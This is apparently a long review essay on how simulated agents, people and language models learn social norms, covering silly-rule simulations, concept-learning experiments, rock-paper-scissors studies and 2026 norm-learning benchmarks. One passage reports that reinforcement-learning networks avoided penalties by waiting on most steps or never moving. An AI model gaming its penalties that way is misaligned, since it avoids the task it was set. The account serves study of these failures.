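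Adding the pointless taboo increased rewards further for a while. In the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten training periods, groups with both taboos earned significantly more than groups with only the important one. The difference in the sixth was no longer significant after Köster and colleagues corrected for making ten comparisons. The pointless taboo therefore sped up learning, but the experiment doesn't show that it made groups better off in the long run.

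The order in which agents learned helps explain this. They first stopped punishing unmarked agents, which had only lost them points. Then they got better at catching marked ones, so the number of successful punishments rose. It fell again as agents learned to avoid taboo berries. When two kinds of berry were taboo, agents broke taboos more often at first and got more practice at punishing. Later they ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with only one taboo.

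Populations that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the next fifth. The correlation was −0.79 among the 15 populations with one taboo and −0.39 among the 15 with two, though the second figure could easily be due to chance. Both are weak evidence that punishment caused the difference, because agents in a group constantly affect each other.

Köster and colleagues therefore also tested agents one at a time. They took copies of agents from different points in training, switched off learning, and put each in a room with only one berry or one marked agent. Agents trained with both taboos were quicker to punish the marked agent and avoided the poisonous berry more. This shows that the difference in behaviour came at least partly from what the agents had learned, and not only from who else was around.

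### Practising punishment

Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit of the extra taboo to a difference between punishing and complying. An agent that has learned to chase and hit a marked agent can use the same skill whichever berry the other agent ate. To comply, it must learn to recognise each forbidden berry, and avoiding the harmless one doesn't teach it to avoid the poisonous one. The extra taboo gives the group more practice at punishing, so punishment follows violations more quickly and reliably, which makes both taboos easier to learn by trial and error.

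This explanation is convincing for the simulation, but it makes the skill of punishing unusually easy to transfer. Both taboos produce the same mark, so a punisher never has to work out whether anyone has broken a rule, or which one. A villager who is good at spotting the wrong boarding foot may have no idea how low the stock is, so only her skill at confronting people would transfer. It would be useful to repeat the experiment without marks, so that agents had to recognise each violation from what they saw.

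With this reservation, the result suggests that adding a rule could make an important one easier to learn. Rule A and the boarding rule together take more words to describe than Rule A alone, and a newcomer generally needs more labelled observations to learn both if the labels are equally reliable. But suppose that enforcing the boarding rule gives the neighbours enough practice to reduce the share of wrong labels from 40% to 10%. By the earlier formula for random errors, the newcomer then needs only a sixteenth as many observations, so she could learn both rules from less evidence than Rule A alone would have taken. These error rates are invented for illustration, since Köster and colleagues didn't measure anything equivalent.

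The benefit depends on the neighbours still having something to learn. In the simulation, all the agents start out equally ignorant, but a newcomer usually joins people who have been enforcing their rules for years, so another silly rule would add little to their skill. She might still learn from it that they enforce rules, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model.

More rules also make an unexplained sanction harder to interpret. Agents in the simulation eat one berry at a time, so a quick punishment is probably for the last berry eaten. But a newcomer who comes ashore and finds that nobody will speak to them may have broken any of several dozen rules. The neighbours also have limited time, and if they use it to enforce rules about which foot to board a boat with, they may miss the fisher who is overfishing the bay.

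People also need violations to practise punishing. If everyone already boards correctly, nobody can practise by enforcing the boarding rule, and newcomers see no sanctions to learn from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem because their punishers signal in every interaction, whether or not anyone breaks a rule.

A silly rule can also do more harm than good. In the berry world, the group loses 20 points for each correct punishment. A poisoned agent loses 3 points per berry, so it would have to eat nearly seven berries to lose as much. When an agent punishes an unmarked one, the group loses 55 points and the punished agent learns to avoid something harmless. If an extra taboo causes many such mistakes, the group may be better off without it. People who have become good at punishing can also use that skill to enforce harmful norms.

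There doesn't appear to be an independent replication. A 2020 preprint also placed the benefit in the middle of training, but it came from the same project. Köster and colleagues say their result does not show why silly rules evolved in human societies. They gave their agents a large reward for punishing and did not explain where such a reward would come from.

Research on people gives some reason to doubt that they learn in the same order. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, children's early enforcement builds on their early compliance. People tend to like familiar behaviour and feel uneasy when something unexpected happens, so they are friendlier to those who behave as usual. If this is enough to produce enforcement, people may need much less practice at it than the simulation suggests. Enforcement skills may also transfer less well between communities than between rules, because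 societies differ a good deal in their informal rules about how to punish (*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*).

People also comply when nobody can punish them, unlike Köster and colleagues' agents, which avoid the harmless taboo berry only because others have punished them for eating it. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) gave online participants an arbitrary rule that was costly to follow. Between 55% and 70% followed it, although they were alone and anonymous and breaking it would have hurt nobody. A newcomer who sees villagers follow a pointless rule therefore can't be sure that anyone would object if she broke it.

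## How people learn simple and complex rules

People find some rules much harder to learn than others, even when nobody punishes mistakes and every example comes with the right answer. In 1961, the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied rules that use three yes/no features to sort eight objects into two groups of four. These rules fall into six types if we ignore which feature fills which role. The table restates them as fishing norms, leaving out whether a neighbour has fished.

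| Type | Fishing is forbidden when | Facts that matter | Literals, by Feldman's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | the stock is low | 1 | 1 |
| II | exactly one of "low" and "spawning" holds | 2 | 4 |
| III | the stock is low, or for elders, when it is spawning season instead | 3 | 6 |
| IV | at least two of the three facts hold | 3 | 6 |
| V | the stock is low, but with the verdict reversed for elders in the spawning season | 3 | 6 |
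| VI | an odd number of the three facts hold | 3 | 10 |

People found type I easiest, then type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest. Type I is Rule A, and type VI is Rule C with three facts instead of four.

### Formula length and difficulty

This order roughly matches the length of the shortest formula for each type, as Feldman pointed out in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). He thought the match was closer than it is, because he shortened the formulas with rules of thumb that missed shorter versions of two of them. Type III can be written as "low and not elder, or spawning and elder", which has four literals, and type IV takes five. Types II and III therefore tie at four literals, although people find type II easier, probably because it depends on two facts and type III on three. This would fit Kendall and Oprea's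 finding that the number of things a person has to attend to predicts how hard a rule is to infer.

To test more rules, Feldman showed people drawings of amoebas that differed in three or four features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. Participants first saw every possible amoeba together on a screen for 10 to 20 seconds, sorted into members and non-members of a species. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and had to say which were members. The experiments covered 41 types of rule, including Rule B's type.

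Accuracy fell as formulas got longer, and people did better when the group Feldman called the species was the smaller one. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy between rules. The effect of group size may explain an old finding that people learn "and" more easily than "or". The rules "low and spawning" and "low or spawning" have the same length and the same structure, with the groups swapped, but with four facts the first picks out four of the sixteen situations and the second picks out twelve.

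Because participants saw every case, the experiment measured how well they could take in and remember a rule, not how well they could infer one from partial evidence. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on the result, called it important but asked how far it would extend beyond rules about yes/no features. Fass and Feldman (2002) partly addressed this question in *Categorization Under Complexity*, finding that description length also accounted well for how people learned categories laid out in two dimensions, both regular and highly irregular.

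### Weighing simplicity against exceptions

After a few examples, some of which may be misleading, what a person should believe depends on more than the length of the possible rules. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) models this with a grammar that builds rules from features and logical connectives. As in the norm grammar described earlier, longer rules start out less probable. The model also allows a small chance that any example is an outlier, so each example that a rule gets wrong lowers the rule's probability without ruling it out.

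Suppose a newcomer is choosing between Rules A and B, and each example that a rule gets wrong divides its odds by 10. Rule B was seven bits longer in the code used earlier, so she starts out favouring Rule A by 2⁷ = 128 to 1. If she sees two elders fish at low stock with everyone's approval, which Rule A gets wrong, she still slightly favours Rule A, by 128 to 100. A third such trip makes Rule B about eight times as likely as Rule A.

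After two trips, she would be close to undecided about whether elders may fish at low stock. A learner who divides her belief among several exact rules will therefore give graded responses, which helps answer psychologists' long-standing objection that rules are all or nothing while people's categories have fuzzy edges. Goodman and colleagues found that the model's predictions agreed well with people's judgements in several classic experiments and in a new one with seven features, both on average and for individual participants.

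The model's predictions depend on which connectives its grammar contains. If people had "exclusive or" as a basic connective, type VI would take only three literals and should be easier than type IV. People find type VI harder, which is evidence that they don't think in such a language, or at least that "exclusive or" is hard for them to use. An experimenter who measures difficulty by formula length is therefore also testing a guess about the language people think in.

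### Deciding whether there is a norm

Unlike the people sorting amoebas, newcomers often don't know there is a rule to find. Tan and Ong's scenes with the restaurant tray and the dropped paper are closer to a newcomer's situation. Some participants judged how likely the norm was to begin with and how people would act with and without it. Tan and Ong used these answers to set up their models, then tested how well the models predicted what about 50 other participants in each scene would conclude from the characters' behaviour.

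They compared three complete models. In the first, the combined model described earlier, a norm changes what people want and also directly affects what they do. In the second, it only affects what they do directly, and in the third, it affects what they do only by changing what they want. The first model fitted best in the littering scene, with a correlation of 0.93, against 0.89 for the second and 0.83 for the third. The order was reversed in the tray scene, where the third model had a correlation of 0.98, the second 0.97 and the first 0.94.

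Tan and Ong prefer the first model. Their better reason is that participants' other answers contradicted the assumptions of the other two models. Participants expected a norm to change people's desires, but they also expected it to make a difference between two people with the same desires. The correlations alone are too close, and too inconsistent between scenes, to show which model is best.

The scenes were also too familiar. Many participants were certain of the norm before anybody had acted, so watching someone comply couldn't make them more certain. The experiment was therefore better at detecting when people lost confidence in a norm than when they gained it. Tan and Ong suggest repeating it in an alien setting where people have no idea what the norms might be. Participants also didn't have to work out for themselves what the norm might be, as a newcomer would, because the questions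 stated it and they only had to judge how likely it was.

### How far a rule reaches

Suppose villagers shun a man for cutting a neighbour's boat loose. A newcomer who sees this has to decide whether the norm forbids only setting boats adrift or also letting one drift away. The first would be an act-based rule, which prohibits causing an outcome but not allowing it.

Nichols and colleagues studied how people infer a rule's scope from examples. They gave participants sample violations in which somebody caused an outcome, according to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work. Participants extended the rule to other acts that caused similar outcomes, but not to failures to prevent them. The size principle can explain this. A rule that forbids only causing the outcome covers fewer kinds of violation than one that also forbids failing to prevent it. If the broader rule applied,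 it would be a coincidence that every example involved an act.

But people need less evidence than the size principle suggests. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants inferred an act-based rule from a single violation. If there are as many ways to allow an outcome as to cause it, one example favours the act-based rule by only 2 to 1, so participants must already have expected the rule to be act-based.

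This expectation may be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have learned it because most of the rules they have met were act-based. They call such a belief about rules in general an overhypothesis. If nine out of ten norms in a newcomer's previous villages were act-based, she would favour the act-based reading of a new norm by 9 to 1 before seeing any violation and by 18 to 1 after seeing one. If they are right, a newcomer from a village with many duties to help would need more examples before settling on the narrow reading.

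In *Rational rules*, Nichols extends the approach to other expectations, including the principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. A newcomer who held this principle would treat unseen actions as permitted, whereas Scheutz and Little's program treated them all as forbidden. The account is less convincing for norms with several kinds of excuse. A villager who cuts a boat loose by mistake, or to stop it from crushing a swimmer, may escape blame, but a learner could not infer either excuse from a few examples of blameworthy acts.

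### Copying steps that do nothing

Tan and Ong cite a 2016 study by Marco Schmidt and colleagues in which three-year-olds inferred a norm after seeing a single action. Children also over-imitate, copying steps that plainly contribute nothing to the result.

Children seem to be selective about copying useless actions. In a 2013 study by Stefanie Keupp, Tanya Behne and Hannes Rakoczy, an adult showed preschool children a sequence of actions that included a useless step. The children were more inclined to object when a puppet left out that step if the adult had presented the sequence as the proper way to play a game than if the adult had presented it as a means to an end. Keupp and colleagues later found that children also considered the material cost of copying a useless step.

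This behaviour makes sense for a newcomer who can't yet tell which steps are norms. A child who watched the Awá make arrows would be right to copy the silly rules too. Copying one unnecessary step usually does little harm. But if the child then scolds others for leaving it out, the mistaken inference can become a norm, as it did among Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated agents.

### Finding the rule behind an opponent's moves

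In category experiments, people learn from labelled examples that don't depend on their actions, whereas in a repeated game they see only their opponent's sequence of moves. *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (Brockbank, 2023) reports experiments, conducted with Edward Vul, in which people played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program. In the first experiment, 217 students each faced one of seven programs. Each program followed its rule in 90% of rounds and made one of the other two moves in the rest, so a player who knew the rule could win about 90% of the time, compared with a third of the time by guessing.

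| What the program's next move depended on | Cases to learn | Programs | Average share of rounds won by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous move, either its own or the person's | 1 | 4 | 59% to 67% |
| The result of the previous round | 3 | 2 | 40% to 41% |
| That result, and how the program had last changed its move | 9 | 1 | 34% |

A rule with one case might be "play the move that beats your last move". A rule with three cases might be "after a win, repeat your last move; after a loss, play the move that beats it; after a tie, play the move it beats".

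People learned the one-case rules quickly and exploited them for most of the game. Against the three-case rules, they did better than chance only in the last 100 rounds, and even then they won reliably only after ties. They may not have learned even this part of the rule because, as Brockbank notes, a player who habitually changed moves in one direction could also win more often after ties. Against the nine-case rule, people never did better than chance.

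They had enough data to find the rule. If the nine cases came up equally often, 300 rounds would contain about 33 examples of each, and the program followed its rule in 90% of them. Someone who knew which nine cases to tally, and did so on paper, would have found the rule long before the end. The difficulty must be in keeping the tallies or in thinking of the right cases to tally.

Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, tried to separate these possibilities with a language-model agent that proposes and tests hypotheses about its opponent. Against the same seven programs, the agent succeeded and failed much as people had. When the researchers described each program's strategy to the agent in words, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven. They conclude that the main obstacle is coming up with the right hypothesis. This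 is plausible for people too, since Oprea's participants could follow rules with four states once they knew them. But a language model can fail in similar ways to people for different reasons. Describing the strategies to human players would test the explanation directly.

### Hiding a pattern of one's own

In a second experiment, Brockbank reversed the roles, so that eight programs looked for patterns in the moves of 192 people and tried to exploit them. The two simplest programs tracked only how each person's move related to their own previous move or to the program's. Of the people who played these two, 17 out of 21 beat one and 22 out of 26 beat the other. Programs that tracked somewhat more detail roughly broke even or lost.

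The three most complex programs used combinations of two or three earlier moves and consistently beat people. Only 4 out of 20 people at least broke even against one of the two most successful programs, and only 4 out of 26 did against the other. People could therefore suppress or change a simple pattern that an opponent was exploiting, but they kept producing complex ones.

This matters when the people being observed want to mislead the observer. A fisher who knows that the inspector counts his trips on low-stock mornings can easily change that number. He may find it harder to disguise how his trips depend on the combination of yesterday's catch, the weather and where the inspector last stood. The comparison with rock-paper-scissors is limited, because a player tries to be unpredictable, while a pretender tries to imitate a particular rule and can simply follow it. An inspector would also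 need a program to find such patterns, since people are poor at detecting them.

People find some patterns in each other's play. In *Adaptive Reasoning in Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Brockbank and Vul had 58 fixed pairs of people play 300 rounds each. According to Brockbank, one player in a pair often won more than chance would explain. His analysis suggests that people's moves contained complex patterns but their opponents exploited only simple ones.

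### What makes a single game hard

A fisher's behaviour is also harder to interpret if he finds his decision difficult. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-player games with two options per player. Participants each played 20 different games without being told any results, so the study shows how people approach an unfamiliar game, not how they learn.

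The researchers scored theories on a scale where 0% means predicting no better than random guessing and 100% means predicting as well as a neural network trained on the choices. The assumption that people play an equilibrium scored 24%. A model of noisily rational, risk-averse players who expect the other player to choose at random scored 82%. Letting the amount of noise, the beliefs about the other player's noise and the depth of reasoning vary from game to game raised the score to 97%.

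A model can achieve most of this improvement without varying the depth of reasoning. A model in which everyone reasons two steps ahead, but noise varies between games, scored 96%. Variation in how well people responded to their own beliefs mattered more than variation in how noisy they expected others to be.

Zhu and colleagues then looked for features that made people's choices noisier. Games were harder if finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, or if one option was better in some respects and worse in others. The size and spread of the payoffs and inequality between the players also mattered. A complexity score based on such features weakly predicted which of 500 new games would make people slower and less sure of their choices, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.24.

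An observer who infers norms from behaviour therefore cannot treat β as a fixed trait of a person. In the earlier example, a fisher with β = 1 who stayed ashore provided evidence of about 6 to 1 in favour of a norm. If the decision is complicated enough to lower his β to 0.3, staying ashore favours the norm by only about 1.6 to 1. An observer who measured β in easy situations would overestimate it in hard ones.

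### From categories to people who respond

In experiments with both categories and opponents, people do well when one fact decides the answer and badly when they must combine several. The rock-paper-scissors programs don't test whether the same measure of complexity explains both results, because their rules became longer, involved more facts and required more memory all at once. Any of these changes could explain why people failed.

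The tasks also differ in what the learner has to discover. Feldman's participants could see all the relevant features on one screen, but a player facing an opponent has to guess which past events matter, and each additional round she considers multiplies the number of possible histories. Her own moves also determine which cases she sees. If she always repeats a winning move, she won't find out how the opponent would have responded if she had switched.

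People who reason well about a game do not necessarily learn well from an opponent. Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, measured both abilities in the same people. In a repeated competitive game, most participants seemed to consider how their own choices would influence the other player, and fewer than 10% simply repeated choices that had been rewarded. But the sophistication of their learning had no direct relation to how well they reasoned in games played once. Results on first encounters, such as Zhu and colleagues', may therefore do little to predict who will adapt well later.

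A village norm is probably harder to learn than an amoeba species, because nobody lays out the sixteen situations. But it should be easier than a nine-case program, because villagers react to mistakes and often share a reason for the rule. Brockbank suggests that people did poorly at rock-paper-scissors partly because they could not explain the moves by what the opponent knew or wanted. In a separate experiment on a physical task, people worked out their partner's mistaken beliefs and corrected for them.

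A newcomer can similarly guess Rule A if she thinks the villagers want to protect the fish, and Rule B if she thinks they respect their elders. No such motive suggests Rule C, so she is least likely to consider it. It would also be the hardest of the three to learn, judging by formula length.

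## How language-model agents learn hidden norms

Language models have read about many social rules and the reasons for them, so a model that keeps quiet in a simulated library may have learned nothing from the people in it. To test whether models can learn a norm from behaviour, researchers use norms that no model could have read about. Two benchmarks from 2026 use silly rules, such as leaving a café only by the left door or putting a dagger symbol in every message.

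### A café with one arbitrary rule

The newcomer in NormGym enters a small grid world with five to nine other agents. It has to reach one place, such as the counter, and then leave by a door. At each step it moves one square or waits. An agent can break the community's norm, but a red cross that everyone can see then marks it for one step. A violation takes away 20 points and each goal earns 10, so one violation cancels the points from both goals.

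Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms in four families:

- Access (12 norms) restricts where agents may go, for example by forbidding the left door.
- Procedure (11 norms) restricts how or when they may move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination (16 norms) sets the shape of the queue at the counter, for example one step to the left and then straight back.
- Allocation (11 norms) shares out space, seats or doors, for example by giving orange, green and blue shirts a door each.

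The newcomer has 200 steps in the café to learn the norm. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can usually observe sanctions. At each step, the newcomer records its belief about the norm and its confidence in that belief. It then uses its final belief in six test episodes, three in the café and three in a layout it has not seen, such as a bank or a pharmacy. In every test the shortest route breaks the norm, so a newcomer can't comply by luck. An episode counts as a joint success if the newcomer reaches both goals without violating the norm.

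| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Four smaller open models scored 4% or less overall. Opus 5, the strongest model, reached 95.7% of its goals in the café, so the errand itself was not the problem for it. Sol succeeded about twice as often when it knew the norm, which indicates that obeying the norm was not its main problem. The rock-paper-scissors agent described earlier also improved once researchers told it its opponent's strategy.

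The scores in new layouts are only slightly lower, so the models mostly learned something more general than a safe path through one café.

Li and colleagues also report a human score of 88%, which counts only the best result for each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. If every attempt were simply a success or a failure, a success rate of 41% would be enough to produce a score of 88%. The score shows that people can solve most of the tasks, which is all Li and colleagues wanted to check, but not that a typical person does better than Opus 5.

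Ordinary reinforcement learning did much worse than the best language models, even with far more experience. Li and colleagues trained separate networks for each norm for a million steps. Without penalties, the networks completed almost all their errands in the café and ignored the norm. With penalties, they learned to avoid breaking the norm by often doing nothing. They waited on about 55% of steps and never moved in about a fifth of the test episodes.

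### Plenty of evidence, little of it used

The models seem to have enough evidence. By the earlier bound for a finite class, a learner who knew the list of 50 norms would need about 70 labelled observations to be 95% sure of a rule that is wrong at most 10% of the time. In 200 steps the newcomer sees at least a thousand turns by other agents, each with or without a red cross. The models have no such list, and the turns of a few agents are far from independent, but a thousand turns is more than ten times the number the bound requires.

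To measure what the models learned from this evidence, Li and colleagues had Sol score every stated belief against the true norm on a scale from 1 to 7. People who reviewed 300 of these scores agreed with about 70% and disagreed with about 14%. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps, then levelled off well below the maximum score. The agents kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned, but learned little more from the sanctions.

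Models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent's violation, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one episode, Sol decided at step 40 that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves and received no penalty. Every violation in this world brings a penalty, so one such move was enough to refute the belief. Sol gave it up only at step 96, when it received a penalty for its own move.

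Human participants reported the opposite habit. Most said that they had relied on watching others, or on watching and their own mistakes equally.

The models may neglect other agents partly because of how the evidence is presented. The prompt includes a written notice when the newcomer has just been sanctioned, but marks a sanction on another agent with a cross in the picture. The model's memory also covers only the last ten steps, apart from a few steps with sanctions. These limits are unlikely to explain all of the neglect, because at three such moves per step, Sol's memory would have held about thirty counterexamples at any time. A version of the test that listed every agent's sanctions in words would show how much the format matters.

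A newcomer that learns only from its own violations has to break a norm to learn it, even when it could have watched someone else make the same mistake.

The models' final beliefs also included many rules that did not exist. Li and colleagues split each final belief into separate rules and classified them, again using Sol. In Opus 5's beliefs, 43% of the rules were spurious and another 29% only repeated task instructions. Sol wrote fewer rules, and 34% of them were at least partly correct. In one case, Opus 5 described the shape of the queue correctly but added a compulsory route to the exit and several areas to keep out of.

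Such additions often don't affect the test result, because a newcomer that walks around a harmless area can still finish its errand. Joint success can therefore overstate how well the agent has learned the norms. The same beliefs would do more harm if the agent had to judge others.

### Training on some norms and testing on others

Training might teach models that neglect what others do to pay attention to it. Li and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, using 33 of the norms for training and 17 for the test. They trained it separately for each family on one of four exercises: picking the norm from a list, choosing a permitted action, judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, or a mixture of the last two.

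The model got much better at the exercises. For example, its accuracy in judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4% to 79.9% on norms not seen in training. But in the full test with the 17 new norms, the mixed exercise raised joint success only from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes), and no single exercise raised it above 3.9%. The new norms also closely resembled the old ones. A model trained on "everyone leaves by the left door" might be tested on "everyone leaves by the bottom door".

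After training, the model's beliefs still barely changed when it saw what other agents did. Judging a move when asked is evidently a different skill from noticing, unprompted, that a move is worth thinking about. The result comes from one small model, so it is weak evidence about whether training would help a larger one.

### Do the families measure complexity?

Among the four families of norms, those that can depend on more information did not always produce lower scores. An access norm depends only on the square that an agent enters. A procedure norm can also depend on the clock or on the agent's earlier moves, and coordination and allocation norms can depend on all the other agents. Opus 5 did almost as well with queues as with access, and worst with allocation. Sol did worst with queues, and at least as well with allocation as with procedure.

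No single scale of complexity can produce both orders. Two scales could, if the models in effect describe rules in different languages.

The scores are also imprecise. All three café tests of a norm start from the same learned belief, so the eleven allocation norms provide at most eleven independent results for each model. The difference of 18 percentage points between Opus 5 and Sol on allocation could easily be chance, though their 46-point difference on coordination, over sixteen norms, is much harder to attribute to chance. Sol also struggled with queues mainly because it failed to infer the norm. When it knew the norm, its score rose by 71 points, compared with 31 to 39 points for the other families.

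Li and colleagues describe the families as design categories and do not claim that one is more complex than another. Each family includes both simple and complicated norms. The allocation family, for example, has a limit of one agent in a marked zone and a rule that assigns each of three groups its own seating area.

The newcomer also sees many more relevant acts under "move only on even turns" than under "leave by the left door", because an agent moves on most turns but leaves only once per errand. Even so, all three leading models scored higher on access than on procedure.

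Three norms on the list form a better scale. They require agents to wait after every move, after two moves in a row, and after three in a row. Checking them takes a machine with two, three and four states respectively, while the wording, the evidence and the errand stay almost the same. Comparing scores along a series like this would show more about complexity than comparing averages over whole families.

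### A debate with a condition of entry

Norms about text are easier to grade. In *Reading the Room*, the newcomer is a small model, Gemma-3 4B. It answers 50 difficult exam questions and discusses each with two other agents, both running on GPT-5 nano, who know a norm about how messages must look. If the newcomer's message satisfies the norm, they share their answers and reasoning, which helps the newcomer get the question right. Otherwise they reply only "No response." At first the newcomer only watches, and by the last question it always takes part.

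The 48 norms are easy to follow for anyone who knows them. One requires a check mark somewhere in the message, another requires exactly three paragraphs, and a third requires replacing every "and" with the invented word "drendal".

Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer nothing but a record of its last ten discussions. It rarely followed the norm, even when they used Claude Sonnet. They then added what they call a normative module, a separate step in which a model edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

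- Direct edit shows the model earlier conversations and asks it to make the message consistent with them. The model never has to state the norm.
- Infer and edit asks the model to describe the norm in a sentence or two, then to edit the message to fit the description.
- The contrastive design also shows the model messages that the other agents refused to answer.
- The theory-of-mind design also keeps notes on what each of the other agents seems to believe about the norm.

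Direct edit worked best on average, with 61% of messages following the norm. Stating a rule and following it were separate abilities. Infer and edit reached 63% with the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. When a weak model writes down the wrong rule, it edits every message to fit that rule.

Having the model also consider what the others thought about the newcomer barely improved how often it followed the norm. In a test on six norms with Qwen3 8B, the theory-of-mind design followed the norm 20.0% of the time without this extra reasoning and 21.1% with it.

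### Failing to infer and failing to carry out

Some kinds of norm were much harder than others.

| What the norm requires | Share of messages that complied |
|---|---|
| A symbol, emoji or fixed phrase somewhere | 0.608 |
| At least a certain number of uses | 0.418 |
| Control over the whole message | 0.317 |
| An invented word in place of an ordinary one | 0.301 |
| An exact number of uses | 0.172 |

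These figures combine two failures, since a message can break a norm because the model hasn't found the norm or because it can't apply it. They therefore don't show which of the two explains the difference, though they appear to fit the expected effect of complexity, as "exactly twice" sets two limits and "at least twice" sets only one.

Rules that require exact counts are hard to apply. A model that has learned it must use the word "true" exactly twice has to avoid the word everywhere else, including in sentences it edits for other reasons. Replacing every "and" also requires consistency throughout the message, and only 15% of messages met this rule. A check mark only has to be added once, and 79% of messages included it. Even Gemma 4 31B, which did best overall, met exact requirements only 28% of the time.

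Some norms are also easier to meet by accident. Many messages have three paragraphs even if their author hasn't noticed that the others insist on at least three, but few contain the word "true" exactly twice. Li and colleagues designed their tests to exclude accidental compliance. To measure how well Sol could carry out a norm, they told it what the norm was. The debate needs a similar comparison, in which each module is given the true norm and only has to edit the message.

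The instructions to the modules may have caused some of the failures. According to the theory-of-mind prompts, the norm does not concern differences in length, yet two of the 48 norms require messages of fewer than 30 or 50 words. A model that follows this instruction would rule out the correct norm in those two cases. In the contrastive design, the editing prompt specifies plain text without special characters, although about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. A model could infer such a norm correctly and still break it by following the editing prompt.

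Rules of the same length can also produce very different results. With Qwen3 8B and direct edit, 62% of messages followed a norm that required them to begin with the invented word "gramblix", but only 1.6% did when the required word was "zorbax". With the contrastive design, the same model used a star symbol in 79% of messages when the norm required one, but never used a star emoji when the norm required that instead. Wynn and colleagues conclude that surface form can matter as much as the abstract complexity of a rule. They suggest that the results may depend on how a model splits words into pieces, the templates it has learned and the examples it happened to see.

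These are extreme cases from a large set of combinations, though. Averaged over all designs and models, compliance was 34% for "gramblix" and 19% for "zorbax", a difference that could be due to chance, and the two stars were almost equal. So there is little reason to think "gramblix" is an easier word in general. A model's success with one rule is weak evidence of how it will do with the next, even if the same formula would describe both.

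### Copying habits that nobody enforces

The debate becomes harder when the other agents have habits of their own. Wynn and colleagues gave individual agents quirks that the group never enforced, such as using a particular word, and counted how often the newcomer copied these quirks.

Modules that followed the norm better also over-imitated more. In one case the norm required a lightning symbol, which the theory-of-mind module correctly identified, but its description also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required. The description even assigned lightning to paragraphs and stars to secondary points. In another case the norm required a star, but the contrastive module identified only "velmish". The designs that examined refusals copied somewhat less than infer and edit did, but a more accurate description of the norm did not lead to less copying.

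The evidence could be enough to distinguish the norm from an agent's quirks. If only one agent has a habit, the group still accepts the other agent's messages, which lack it. The crossing-off method for and-rules would therefore eliminate the habit as part of the norm.

But a model that over-imitates may still be able to tell norms from habits. If it suspects four markers, only one of which is required, and copying has no downside, using all four guarantees an answer, while picking one at random works only a quarter of the time. Children also copy useless steps, but less readily when copying has a downside.

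Wynn and colleagues therefore added a drawback to copying. They limited the newcomer's replies to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet or reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and the module were told about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of design and model, whereas a selective learner would have kept the norm and dropped the long-winded habits. With Gemma 4 31B, both measures fell by more than half.

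This is good evidence that the models did not adapt well to the word limit, but it is less clear that indiscriminate copying was the reason. Sonnets and numbered lists also make a small symbol harder to notice, so the models may never have found the norm. A test with the same habits but no word limit would distinguish between the two explanations.

The café experiment suggests the opposite. Li and colleagues took eight norms that Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. Sol's score stayed perfect for six of the norms but fell for the two that forbade using a door. In one of these, Sol took the pauses as signs of a rule about queueing and right of way, and missed the door rule.

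Sol is a much stronger model than those in the debate, which may explain its greater selectivity. But the test was also easy, because Sol had already shown it could learn these norms. Wynn and colleagues go too far when they write that the gap isn't merely a matter of scale, because their newcomer has only four billion parameters and the strongest model in their modules also followed norms best.

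### Changing the rule and keeping the game

The Game of Hidden Rules was designed to isolate the effect of a rule's form by letting researchers change the rule while keeping everything else the same. The board has 36 squares and nine pieces of various shapes and colours, and the player has to put each piece into one of four buckets at the corners. A hidden rule determines which moves the game accepts. The player learns only whether each move was right.

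In *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 18 such rules, one at a time. The networks were transformers, the type of network behind language models, but they were not trained on text and learned only by trial and error. One version received the board as a set of maps, such as a map of all the red pieces, and the other received a list of each piece's colour, shape and position.

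| What the rule uses | Board as maps | Board as a list of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The quarter of the board where a piece lies | easiest | easy |
| Reading order, or distance from the buckets | easy | hard |
| Colour or shape, to choose the bucket | moderate | easiest |
| A fixed order of buckets | hard | moderate |
| Colours or shapes in rotation | hardest | hardest |
| A condition for skipping pieces | hardest | hardest |

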